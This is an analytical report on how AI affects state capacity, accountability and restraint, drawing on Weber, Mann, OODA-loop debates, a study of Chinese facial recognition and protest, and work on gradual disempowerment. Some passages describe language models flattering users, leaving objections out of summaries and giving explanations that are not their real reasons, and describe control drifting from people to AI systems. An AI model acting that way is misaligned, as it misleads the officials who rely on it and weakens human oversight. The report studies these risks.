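# AI, State Power and Accountability at Machine Speed

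## State authority, accountability and restraint, and what machine speed changes

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose military targets, defend computer networks, watch populations and decide who receives benefits. The software often works at machine speed, meaning a pace of sensing, deciding and acting that leaves people too little time to examine each decision. A state that adopts it may be able to do more but lose control of its actions. For example, an army might strike more targets, or a welfare office might close more cases, while the minister in charge could not tell a judge why any particular target or case was selected.

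Whether states face that trade-off depends on four things that people often conflate when they call a government "strong": its right to command, its means of carrying out its commands, its duty to answer for them, and the limits on what it may command. A state can have some of these without the others.

### Authority and the two kinds of state power

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever the basis of that probability. Authority is a narrower concept, which applies when a group will probably obey a person's commands and accepts his claim to give them as legitimate. Weber found three grounds for such a claim: tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader (charisma), and legality. Modern government relies mostly on legality. People obey the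 office rather than the person, and only within the office's scope, so a tax inspector may demand a return but cannot tell the taxpayer how to vote.

Rulers also need a staff. Custom and self-interest help keep officials obedient, but Weber thought them too unreliable without a belief in the ruler's legitimacy. *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) describes two codes of honour within the state. An official may object to an order she thinks wrong, but if her superiors insist, she must carry it out as conscientiously as if she agreed. A political leader must take personal responsibility for what he does and cannot pass it to anyone else.

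Both codes are relevant to AI. A program that ranks benefit claims works without any belief in the ruler's legitimacy, and it will not warn a minister who applies it to the wrong people. The ruler therefore gains a more dependable staff but loses a source of warnings. He still bears responsibility, at least on Weber's account, since a leader who cannot transfer it to his civil servants can hardly transfer it to the software they use.

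Weber's definitions cover a state's right to command better than how far its commands reach. The usual starting point for reach is the sociologist Michael Mann's *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), which distinguishes two meanings of "state power". Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's elite can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Mann illustrates it with the Red Queen from *Alice*, who shouts "off with his head" and gets her way, provided the victim is within reach. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out political decisions across the whole territory. His examples include taxing income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. Infrastructural power is close to what this report means by state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory and population.

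Mann treated the two as independent dimensions and derived four ideal types of state from them. Real states only approximate these types.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came near it |

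The surprising cell is the top right, where democracies are weak in the first sense and very strong in the second. Mann thought Britain mobilised its society more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union. A government that has to bargain with its citizens may get more done through them.

Mann listed techniques that had extended the state's reach over the centuries: a central division of labour, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster communication and transport. AI software that reads records and sorts cases looks like another such technique. But Mann cautioned that none of these techniques belongs to the state alone. They spread through society as a whole, so a new one need not shift the balance between a government and the firms and citizens around it.

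Mann did think that as infrastructural power grows, the state makes more binding rules and becomes more likely to treat individuals and marginal groups despotically. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), an article on the United States, takes this further, arguing that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends in wartime. Poor logistics once protected people by accident, because a subject out of the Red Queen's sight was fairly safe. Fast software with good records removes some of that protection, even if no law changes.

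### Accountability, transparency and restraint

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which may be an official or a whole agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Politicians use the word for almost anything good, but this definition is specific enough for an observer to check whether it is met.

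Every part of that matters. An agency that issues press releases only when it chooses to has no obligation to anyone. A committee that may listen but not ask questions cannot hold the agency to account. Bovens took a middle position in a long-running dispute about consequences. The forum need not punish anybody, but punishment or some other adverse consequence must be possible, or else the actor is only volunteering information. The consequence can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and it can come from someone other than the forum. Many ombudsmen cannot enforce their findings, but a parliament that reads those findings can put pressure on a minister.

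Transparency means openness about what a state does and how it does it. Forums need that openness, but Bovens did not count it as accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Even a body with that duty may be unable to carry it out. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Basel II, a set of international banking rules that required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. The banks did so, but the regulators mostly lacked the technical skill to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and this became clear only in the financial crisis of 2008.

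Restraint means the limits a state observes in using its power, whether they are set by law, institutions or policy. Mann's account of democratic politicians illustrates this. They may dodge taxes and spy on opponents, but they do not openly kill their enemies or seize their property, and people call it a coup when someone does.

An imaginary welfare office shows how these properties come apart. Suppose it uses software to stop payments that look fraudulent.

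- It can stop a payment anywhere in the country within a minute, and no court or committee may ask why. The state has capacity without accountability.
- It publishes its code and its error rates, and claimants still have nowhere to appeal. That is transparency, again without accountability.
- The president forbids stopping payments in winter and keeps his word, though he could lift the ban tomorrow and owe nobody a reason. Here there is restraint, and nobody to enforce it.
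- Parliament questions the minister every week and could dismiss her, but the law lets her stop any payment she likes and parliament approves. She is accountable and hardly restrained.
- A court orders the office to repay 10,000 people, and its records are too poor to find them. The office has legal authority and must answer to the court, but it lacks capacity.

Engin and colleagues have blunt names for the two extremes. Ability without legitimacy is "authoritarian efficiency", and legitimacy without ability is "institutional impotence".

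Speed does not by itself destroy accountability. In Bovens's scheme, an actor answers to a forum after the event, so an official could in principle take her time explaining a decision that took a millisecond. But she has to explain her own conduct, which is difficult if she approved forty recommendations in an hour. She can truthfully say that the software ranked them highly and that she followed procedure, but she may be unable to say why a particular family lost its income, which would leave the forum with no justification to judge.

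### The decision cycle and its slowest step

Military writers usually discuss speed in terms of the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, developed between the 1970s and the 1990s. For example, the sensors of a team defending a government network might record an account copying thousands of files at three in the morning (observe). An analyst uses what she knows of the network and past attacks to work out whether this is a thief or a scheduled backup (orient). The duty officer chooses to cut off the account (decide), and a technician does it (act). The cycle starts again as the team watches what the intruder does next.

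AI helps most with the first two steps. Software can read every log at once, match the pattern against earlier intrusions and propose a response. It can often carry out the response too, so only the choice is left to the officer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decision cycle takes an hour, with 20 minutes for observing, 30 for orienting, 5 for deciding and 5 for acting. An officer's decision takes up about 8 per cent of the cycle. If software does everything else at ten seconds a step, the cycle drops to five and a half minutes, roughly eleven times faster. The officer still takes five minutes to decide, but that is now 91 per cent of the cycle. Further improvement in the software can save at most thirty seconds, so everybody who wants a faster cycle will look for savings in her decision time. *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece on warfare in The Cipher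 Brief, likewise argues that the tools are good, but the cycle runs at human speed when a person is at the "decide" step.

The volume of recommendations causes as much trouble as delay. If the software produces a recommendation every thirty seconds and a proper review takes five minutes, one officer can review only one recommendation in ten. Her superiors can hire nine more officers, let nine recommendations in ten lapse, shorten the review to thirty seconds, or stop asking for approval. Shortening the review is the hardest choice to detect from outside, because an officer still signs everything. It also makes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, more harmful than the other choices do.

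The forum that is supposed to judge the officer has a similar problem. Engin and colleagues observe that oversight in the industrial era was designed for separate decisions, made at human pace, which an institution could review periodically. They describe a parliament that examines a fast system once a session as reviewing a historical record.

Boyd's readers disagree about how much he thought speed was worth. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, presents his logic as running one's own OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) faster than the adversary can run his. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, reads him as saying that the real advantage came from disrupting how the adversary makes sense of events, which speed alone would not do. On that reading, a state that acts quickly on a mistaken understanding of events has gained very little. JAPCC's *Speeding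 Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, warns that framing military AI around the loop may over-emphasise speed at the expense of decision quality.

There is a deeper problem with treating "decide" as the point of control. Boyd's own 1995 sketch puts orientation at the centre, and *The OODA Loop and Lean*, from Slightly East of New, a blog about his ideas, notes that guidance in the sketch runs directly from orientation to action. A pilot who understands the situation often acts without a separate moment of choice. *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, predicts that orientation will become increasingly machine-mediated. A state could therefore keep a person at the "decide" step while software settles most of what she will decide, because the software has already sorted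 the thieves from the backups and drawn up the options. She would still hold a veto, but whether she could use it well would depend on how much of the orienting she could redo in the time she had.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the person's place in the loop

A decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends or ranks actions for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. As the Turkish broadcaster Anews notes, the person who activates it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot selects and attacks its targets. An autonomous weapon does not have to contain AI.

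The same recognition software could be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous one. War Room distinguishes the two by what happens after the software makes a prediction. Targeting tools already attach a confidence score to what they find. In the autonomous system War Room describes, a score above a preset threshold triggers the action without a further human decision. A person still makes a choice, but earlier and in general terms, when setting the threshold. An engineer could turn a decision-support system into an autonomous one by changing very little code, which makes the distinction hard to verify from outside.

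Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated decision, in civil systems as well as weapons. A human *in the loop* must approve each action, a human *on the loop* can only intervene to stop it, and a human *out of the loop* does neither. The first two can be told apart by what happens when the person does nothing, perhaps because she is asleep or overwhelmed. The action is blocked if she is in the loop but goes ahead if she is on it. A supervisor also needs enough time to intervene. If a system cuts off a network account in a fifth of a second, a supervisor who is formally on the loop is out of it in practice.

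None of the three positions guarantees meaningful human control. Such control requires enough information, time and authority to change the outcome, though governments and scholars dispute exactly what it involves. If control fails and harm follows, the state may also face a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for the harm because a machine's behaviour caused it.

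INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* argues that if human-paced steps cannot keep up with events, the question becomes which functions must stay human and which can go to machines. Four views compete over the answer and what is at stake. Some people expect AI to strengthen states because software would carry out leaders' decisions without the distortions that layers of officials add. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out this view and disputes it. Others fear that AI moves control away from officials. INSS's *Losing the Loop* describes authority shifting to the earlier stages of design and authorisation, and spreading among designers, commanders and operators until nobody can say clearly who took an action. Those who worry most about being too slow, including The Cipher Brief, would let machines act by themselves within limits that people set beforehand.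 Engin and colleagues hold that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, however capable the software becomes.

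## The case that AI makes states stronger

People who expect AI to strengthen states usually mean that it will increase state capacity. Most governments have too few staff to apply all their rules, and software can do some of that work very cheaply. The gains could come from cheaper monitoring, faster administration and better coordination between agencies. A ruler might also need fewer soldiers and officials, and this worries people most because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders.

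### Monitoring, administration and coordination

A government can regulate only what it can observe. The anthropologist James C. Scott called a society's visibility to the state "legibility", and states have increased it with birth and death registers and financial reports. AI could extend it a long way. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, give the example of street cameras. At present, an officer looks through the footage after somebody reports a crime. If a model analysed every feed as it arrived, the police would learn of offences that nobody had reported.

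A state has to monitor its own agents as well as its citizens. Hammond's earlier essay *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) draws on a study of the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railways and telegraph lines spread across the country in stages, so the economists could see how the bureaucracy changed as distant officials became easier to monitor. Easier monitoring helped modern bureaucracy grow. The state stayed small and personal, and relied on networks of trust, where monitoring was difficult.

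AI could also speed up office work. Bullock and colleagues imagine several AI agents working on one policy question. One reads the licensing rules, another checks the case law and a third contacts outside parties for data, and an administrator approves or rejects the combined recommendation. This is a forecast, because they are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as software that does at least as well as nine in ten skilled adults at many different kinds of mental work. But AI adds little capacity if officials don't act on what it finds. In a real case they mention, a tax department tried a model that correctly identified fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up the model's flags.

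The coordination gains concern the principal-agent problem. A legislature or minister (the principal) gives an instruction to an agency (the agent), which knows more about the work and may have aims of its own. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AGI systems could pass instructions down more reliably, share information between agencies and help them negotiate their budgets jointly. These gains assume that the software does what its owner wants, which Bullock and colleagues don't take for granted because researchers still disagree about how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend.

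### Officials and soldiers who might refuse

Anyone who has to carry out an order can refuse it, often without open defiance. A clerk loses a file, a police chief reports that the suspects had already left, or a conscript fires over the heads of a crowd. This is the practical reason Weber's rulers needed a staff who believed in them.

Software weakens this check in two ways. Where it does the work alone, no one can refuse an order. Where it only reduces the number of people needed, the ruler can be more selective. If controlling a city takes 1,000 police officers, a ruler has to accept many whose loyalty he doubts. If cameras and software cut the number to 50, he can pick the 50 he trusts most. He could then staff the state with people he personally trusts and still have the reach of a modern bureaucracy, which Mastrorocco and Teso's nineteenth-century politicians could not do.

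There is a little evidence that police forces change in this direction. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police departments in China hired significantly fewer officers a year after they bought AI, and that desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. The study did not measure whether the remaining officers were more loyal or more willing to follow harsh orders, and there is no comparable evidence about soldiers. The argument about armies is therefore mostly an inference from how refusal works.

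Officials can restrain an executive by refusing orders, and this restraint does not depend on statute. If the executive replaced those officials with AI, it would be less restrained even if parliament left every law unchanged. Bullock and colleagues note that human officials bring motivations and loyalties to their jobs, and that nobody knows whether AI agents can reliably copy them. Engineers could build refusals into the software, but whoever controls it could presumably remove them.

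Refusal by officials doesn't always protect people. An official who dislikes a minority can lose its members' files, and a tax inspector can refuse to investigate his friends. An elected government that passes a fair law has good reason to want it applied without such exceptions.

### Better services, or power without consent

The hopeful argument is that AI could make up for staff shortages in government, and that a stronger state would protect people from others who are already powerful. In his 2024 talk *How AI Will Change Democracy*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier points out that benefit claims often pile up because there are too few people to assess them. Companies can ignore many regulations because there are too few people to enforce them. Cameras with AI could look for animal-welfare violations in every slaughterhouse and labour violations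 in every warehouse. That would shift power from corporations to government, and he expects corporations to resist it.

Better software might also correct harm caused by simpler software. The US tax authority audits claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, at a high rate, and the audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues attribute this partly to a program that can handle only simple returns, which poorer people tend to file. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances and also handle the complicated returns of the rich. It would still make mistakes, and Schneier warns that people may struggle to contest them if courts assume the computer is right. Some governments have already used automation to claim debts that people did not owe.

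One fear is that AI could let states punish every minor breach of the law, which Bullock and colleagues call "perfect enforcement". In 2022 the US road-safety regulator had Tesla recall its driving software because the cars rolled slowly through empty junctions without stopping, a habit the software had picked up from human drivers. The law forbids this, but police usually let it pass. Many laws are tolerable only because officials apply them with discretion, and the people who wrote them may never have meant them to apply every time.

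Enforcement of that kind would need less cooperation from the public. Rulers have had to bargain for taxes, information and service, and a ruler who can get more of these without bargaining needs less consent. The cameras that catch an employer breaking safety rules could also identify the workers who organise a strike.

### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) offers a way to reconcile both readings. They argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and roughly in balance. Robinson told *Prospect* that the state is a "despotic leviathan" when it dominates society and an "absent leviathan" when society dominates it. The "shackled leviathan" between them can keep order and provide public goods, but society can control it. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Acemoglu gives China as the despotic case, the Tiv people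 of Nigeria as the absent one, and the United States and Britain as shackled.

Staying in the corridor takes constant effort, because the state and society both keep trying to gain power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this competition the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay where she is. Leaving the corridor may be hard to reverse. Acemoglu told MIT News that a despotic state becomes "more self-reinforcing" the longer it exists, since it weakens the society that might have resisted it.

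Acemoglu's slides define the power of the state as both the elite's ability to dominate society and the capacity of state institutions, which Mann treated separately. If the two are treated as one quantity, software that pays benefits faster also pushes the state towards despotism, unless society grows stronger at the same time. Under Mann's definition, a democracy could gain much more infrastructural power while its leaders still had to negotiate with society as much as before. His version seems better for judging a particular system, because one has to ask who can now do what without anybody's agreement. Acemoglu and Robinson's version better explains why a government that gains reach will be tempted to stop negotiating.

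Bullock and colleagues use the corridor to describe two ways AGI could end a free society. In the despotic one, the state adopts AI faster than society can control it. Surveillance becomes cheap, and agencies turn into what public administration scholars call system-level bureaucracies, where central software makes routine decisions and few officials deal with the public. A handful of people at the top could then control most of what the government does.

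A state fails by being absent when individuals, firms and criminals adopt AI faster than it does. They could use AI to create synthetic identities and financial structures too complex for tax inspectors to follow, and insurgents could use it to coordinate. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could also overwhelm regulators.

Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation argued that liberal democracies are more exposed to this second danger because AI spreads much faster through the private sector and constitutions limit what governments may do with it. He imagines a nearly perfect lie detector. The state could not make a defendant take the test, because the US Constitution protects him from having to incriminate himself. An employer could secretly run it on a video of an employee's face, and the law against compulsory lie-detector tests at work would be very hard to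 enforce. Hammond also argues that a weaker government would not make people freer. Switzerland is one of the most decentralised countries and ranks near the top for freedom, but it has institutions that work. In Afghanistan, the weak state gave the Taliban an opening.

Whether AI strengthens a state depends on whom the state is compared with. A government could become much stronger against protesters but weaker against the companies that sell it the software. Nobody has measured both effects at once, and the best evidence concerns protesters.

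### Facial recognition and protest in China

Beraja and colleagues combined records of unrest in China with records of government procurement. From GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, they took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, comprising protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They then matched almost three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and identified 28,023 contracts that involved public security bodies such as the police.

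Unrest led prefectures (the level of government below a province) to buy more facial-recognition AI. A prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter bought about 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the next. This makes it hard to tell whether the technology reduces unrest. Places with a lot of AI often bought it because they had a lot of unrest, so simply comparing them with other places could make AI look as if it had no effect on unrest or even increased it.

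Their solution was the weather. People are more likely to gather in some conditions than in others, and last year's police purchases don't affect today's thunderstorms. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose, from 18 weather variables and their combinations, the ones that best predicted local unrest, particularly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. That gave them a measure of "conducive weather". They then asked whether the same weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought more AI. In simplified form, they estimated:

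unrest = a × (past AI purchases) + b × (conducive weather) + c × (conducive weather × past AI purchases)

They also controlled for fixed differences between prefectures and between quarters. In the basic version, b was 0.92 and c, the important number, was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest therefore came with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the increase was 0.69, a quarter smaller.

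The effect was larger when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues describe it as a cut of one half, though their coefficients (0.57 against 0.91) imply slightly more. Cameras without the AI made no detectable difference, and neither did facial-recognition AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought. The latter suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect modern or well-run local government.

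There are several reasons for caution. Although the weather is random, the purchases are not, so some unmeasured feature of the places that bought AI might explain the result. The estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the basic version, although it reaches 5 per cent with the full set of controls. News reports from a censored country will miss some unrest. Beraja and colleagues reply that the censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and report finding similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of event. Contracts show what the police bought but reveal little about how they used it. The researchers do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

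They also found that the purchases helped the industry grow. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49 per cent more software, including software for commercial customers. Such firms also became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. Mann's warning that techniques spread beyond the state that uses them applies here too, except that some of the buyers may be other states.

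The unrest data stop in 2020, and later events give weaker support to the idea that the technology strengthens states. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how China's health-code apps, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic, became a source of anger. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November people in several cities demonstrated against pandemic controls by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words for censors to find. In December the government abandoned most controls, though the authorities also detained or pressured some protesters. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop women from going without them, and in January 2026 protesters filled the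 streets in all 31 provinces.

These cases don't refute the Chinese study. A technology could prevent many small local protests and still fail against a national wave, when the police can identify thousands of people but cannot arrest them all. The cases are also a biased sample, because they can't include protests that surveillance prevented. But they do show that the Chinese result can't be used to predict how a regime will fare in a crisis.

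### The autocrat's calibration problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian think the failures have a structural cause, which they call "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the police act. If that score is set lower, the police catch more real opponents but also more harmless people. Better software reduces this trade-off but cannot remove it.

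The difficulty is greatest when real opponents are rare. Suppose a country of 10 million people contains 1,000 real plotters, and the police use a test that flags 99 per cent of plotters (its sensitivity) and clears 99 per cent of innocent people (its specificity). The test flags 990 plotters, but it also flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the 100,980 people flagged is a plotter.

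Moving the threshold changes who suffers from the errors. The first row below shows the test just described, and the other two use invented figures for a stricter and a looser threshold.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Plotters flagged | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 99% | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| 60% and 99.99% (stricter) | 600 | 400 | about 1,000 |
| 99.9% and 90% (looser) | 999 | 1 | 999,900 |

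Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, which is slightly too strong. If specificity reached 99.999 per cent while sensitivity stayed at 99 per cent, the test would flag only about 100 innocent people, and most of the names on the list would be correct. They need to show that no regime will get anywhere near such accuracy, and their argument about false signals supports that better than the arithmetic does.

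A model that predicts disloyalty has to learn from what people say and do. In a country that punishes honest speech, people learn to hide their opinions by using coded words, leaving their phones at home and praising the government in public. The economist Timur Kuran calls this "preference falsification". A model trained on such data learns what obedience looks like, and the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to imitate it. Once they work out which signals the police rely on, they avoid them, and last month's model becomes unreliable.

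Officials also corrupt the data. Local officials have a reason to report fewer incidents when their superiors want stability, and to exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. The companies that sell the software tend to overstate its accuracy. A leader may then trust a precise-looking score more than he would trust an adviser, even though the score is based on the guesses and lies of frightened people. Democracies have an advantage because their governments can learn what people really think from protests, elections and a free press.

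The argument applies much less to facial recognition. A system that compares a passenger's face with a photograph on file doesn't need data on her opinions. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for finding known people in controlled settings. Moscow's metro cameras helped to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, after Russia had left its jurisdiction. Beraja and colleagues found an effect, perhaps because the police they studied had bought tools for identifying people, which is easier than predicting who will rebel.

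### Whether a ruthless regime would mind

The 99,990 innocent people are a problem only for a government that cares about them or has reason to fear them. A regime indifferent to their suffering may consider the software a success because it cut 10 million suspects to about 100,000 and kept nearly all the plotters on the list.

It could then check the list. If each name took an officer one hour, checking the names from a single scan would occupy about 50 officers for a year, which a large police force could easily spare. Checking a new list of that length every week would take more than 2,600 officers. Or it could apply another test of the same accuracy to everybody on the list, leaving about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocent people. That works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the same phone records.

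The regime might even benefit from the errors, because people who believe that the state sees everything censor themselves, even if nobody is watching them. Anastasopoulos and Lian answer that citizens learn from false accusations that obedience will not keep them safe. In the example, though, an obedient person has a 1 per cent chance of being flagged and a plotter has a 99 per cent chance, so obeying is still much safer. Their point becomes persuasive only when errors are much more common, or when officials flag people for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as in Henan.

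But a regime can ignore its errors only up to a point. Each wrongly accused person has relatives and colleagues who may protest, and even the Chinese government, which has little sympathy for protesters, gave up its pandemic controls within weeks of the demonstrations. The more harshly a regime treats the people it flags, the more carefully everyone else hides, so a leader who cares little about errors may also end up with worse information than one who tries to avoid them.

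Events in Iran in January 2026 are consistent with both sides of the argument. The regime was willing to harm innocent people, and it survived the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute its survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias rather than to its cameras, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Governments have long brought in foreign fighters in case local soldiers refuse to shoot, and a government that could rely on machines would not need to.

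## The case that AI moves control away from accountable officials

If a government replaced its soldiers with machines, the people who built and updated the machines and chose what information they act on might not work for the government. People who worry about this accept that AI can increase what a state can do, but they ask whether the officials who have to answer for that extra capacity are still the ones directing it.

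AI could move control away from accountable officials in three ways. Software could prepare decisions so thoroughly that officials do little more than sign them. States could stop needing their citizens' work and taxes, and so lose a practical reason to listen to them. Or the companies that supply the software could decide what governments may do with it. The change would be easy to miss if the law stayed the same, with voters still choosing ministers and ministers still signing orders.

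### Officials who sign what software has prepared

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern, which depends on processing information. Chinese emperors had the right to decide everything, but they could not read every report or see every province, so they depended on the people who read and wrote for them. Niu thinks AI is putting modern officials in the emperors' position, and draws on three dynasties to show how power moved to these intermediaries.

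Under the Qin, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed and some kept quiet. He later prosecuted those who had called it a deer, and after that the court was terrified of him. To send military orders faster than the civil service could, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor read first, and eventually had more power than the chancellor. Under the Ming, secretaries drafted replies to official papers and the emperor approved them in red ink, which was much easier than writing a different reply.

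AI can now do much of what these intermediaries did. Search software ranks the documents an official sees, and other software writes the first draft. Language models also tend to agree with whoever is using them, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. Suppose a minister receives 4,000 submissions on a pension reform and asks a model for a four-page summary with three options. If the summary leaves out an objection that forty doctors raised, she won't know anything is missing. She could check by reading the submissions, but that would take weeks, and signing takes a minute. Niu calls this the "verification gap".

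More time would not necessarily help her, because she might still have only the same three options after a week. No one has to deceive her, either. Niu stresses that modern officials usually hand over the work voluntarily, because there is too much of it.

Ministers have always relied on staff to summarise and draft. But a civil servant who left the doctors out of a summary could at least tell a parliamentary committee why. A model can also produce an explanation, but it may not be the real reason for the omission. The minister could, however, ask a second model to search all 4,000 submissions for objections that the summary omits. Emperors had no comparably easy way to check their secretaries. This would help unless both models overlook the same things. Niu's historical cases cannot show whether AI will do more to widen the verification gap or to close it.

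### What the cross-country regressions can establish

Niu also looked for signs of the problem in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu reasoned that if highly digital administrations absorb their failures internally, fewer should reach the public. To measure the failures that did, Niu used the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures of AI systems. Niu measured digital administration with the UN's Online Service Index, which rates a government's online services from 0 to 1. The regressions compare each country with itself over time, allow for a common trend across the years, and use the previous year's value of the index.

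| Outcome | Explanatory measure | Coefficient (standard error) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers as a share of the workforce (log) | Human Capital Index | 0.492 (0.261) | 10 countries, 80 observations |
| Any AI incident recorded that year | Online Service Index | −1.004 (0.498) | 10 countries, 80 observations |
| Incidents per million people (log) | Online Service Index | −0.018 (0.124) | 10 countries, 80 observations |
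| Any AI incident recorded that year (logit model) | Online Service Index | −6.337 (3.190) | 6 countries, 48 observations |

A 0.1 rise in a country's online services index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident there the following year. That estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimate from the logit model, which suits yes-or-no outcomes better, is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the model could use only six of the ten countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never.

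These results are very weak evidence about whether officials are losing control. A country might record fewer failures because fewer occur, and Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out. The measures also don't closely match the theory. The index rates online services, and a government can have an excellent tax website without using AI to advise anyone. The database covers private companies as well as governments, so a crash involving a self-driving car counts as an incident.

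Niu's analysis also has statistical problems. The UN publishes its index every two years, so some of the annual values must be repeats or estimates, and the 80 observations contain less information than 80 separate measurements would. Standard errors are unreliable with only ten countries. Niu says the model of incident rates covers only cases where an incident had come to light, but reports all 80 observations for it, so its null result is hard to interpret.

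Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe", which may overstate its strength. The argument rests more on two scandals, over automated welfare debts in Australia and childcare benefits in the Netherlands, in which harm built up while highly digital administrations seemed to outsiders to be working well. They show that serious failures can exist without visible signs of trouble. But these two cases are known because the failures eventually came to light, so they can't show how often an apparently good record is misleading. An experiment that gave some officials the full files and others only an AI summary would test the mechanism much more directly.

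### States that need their citizens less

A minister who only signs prepared decisions can still lose the next election. But *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of what makes governments serve their citizens, and perhaps the smaller part. Governments also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and the civil service. This dependence is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

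The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states' dependence on their citizens helped to produce representative government. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Most tax collection still relies on people paying without coercion, and even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff his secret police. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens. Their rulers can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

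AI could put many more states in a similar position. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue might come from the companies that owned them. A government that funded a power station for data centres instead of a university would then lose little revenue. Automated security forces would not refuse its orders. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to use without AI help.

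Control could pass from officials to AI systems without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push governments towards using AI, because a country that insisted on human administrators and soldiers could fall behind its rivals. For a long time the results might look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant, so they might lose control along with everybody else. Society would then grow weaker, in the sense of Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor, even if nobody had set out to weaken it.

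This is a forecast, and no state is in that condition yet. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US national income has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. A long fall in that share would be one early sign that they were right.

The comparison with oil also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kulveit and colleagues draw. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. The theory also has trouble explaining pensioners, who do no military service and mostly no longer work, yet political parties court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that Norway still needs human workers and police officers, and that the workers who fund pensions expect to draw them one day. But if so, no existing country really tests the theory. Norway does suggest that institutions have a better chance of surviving if they are strong before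 the state comes to need its citizens less.

### Suppliers that governments find hard to question

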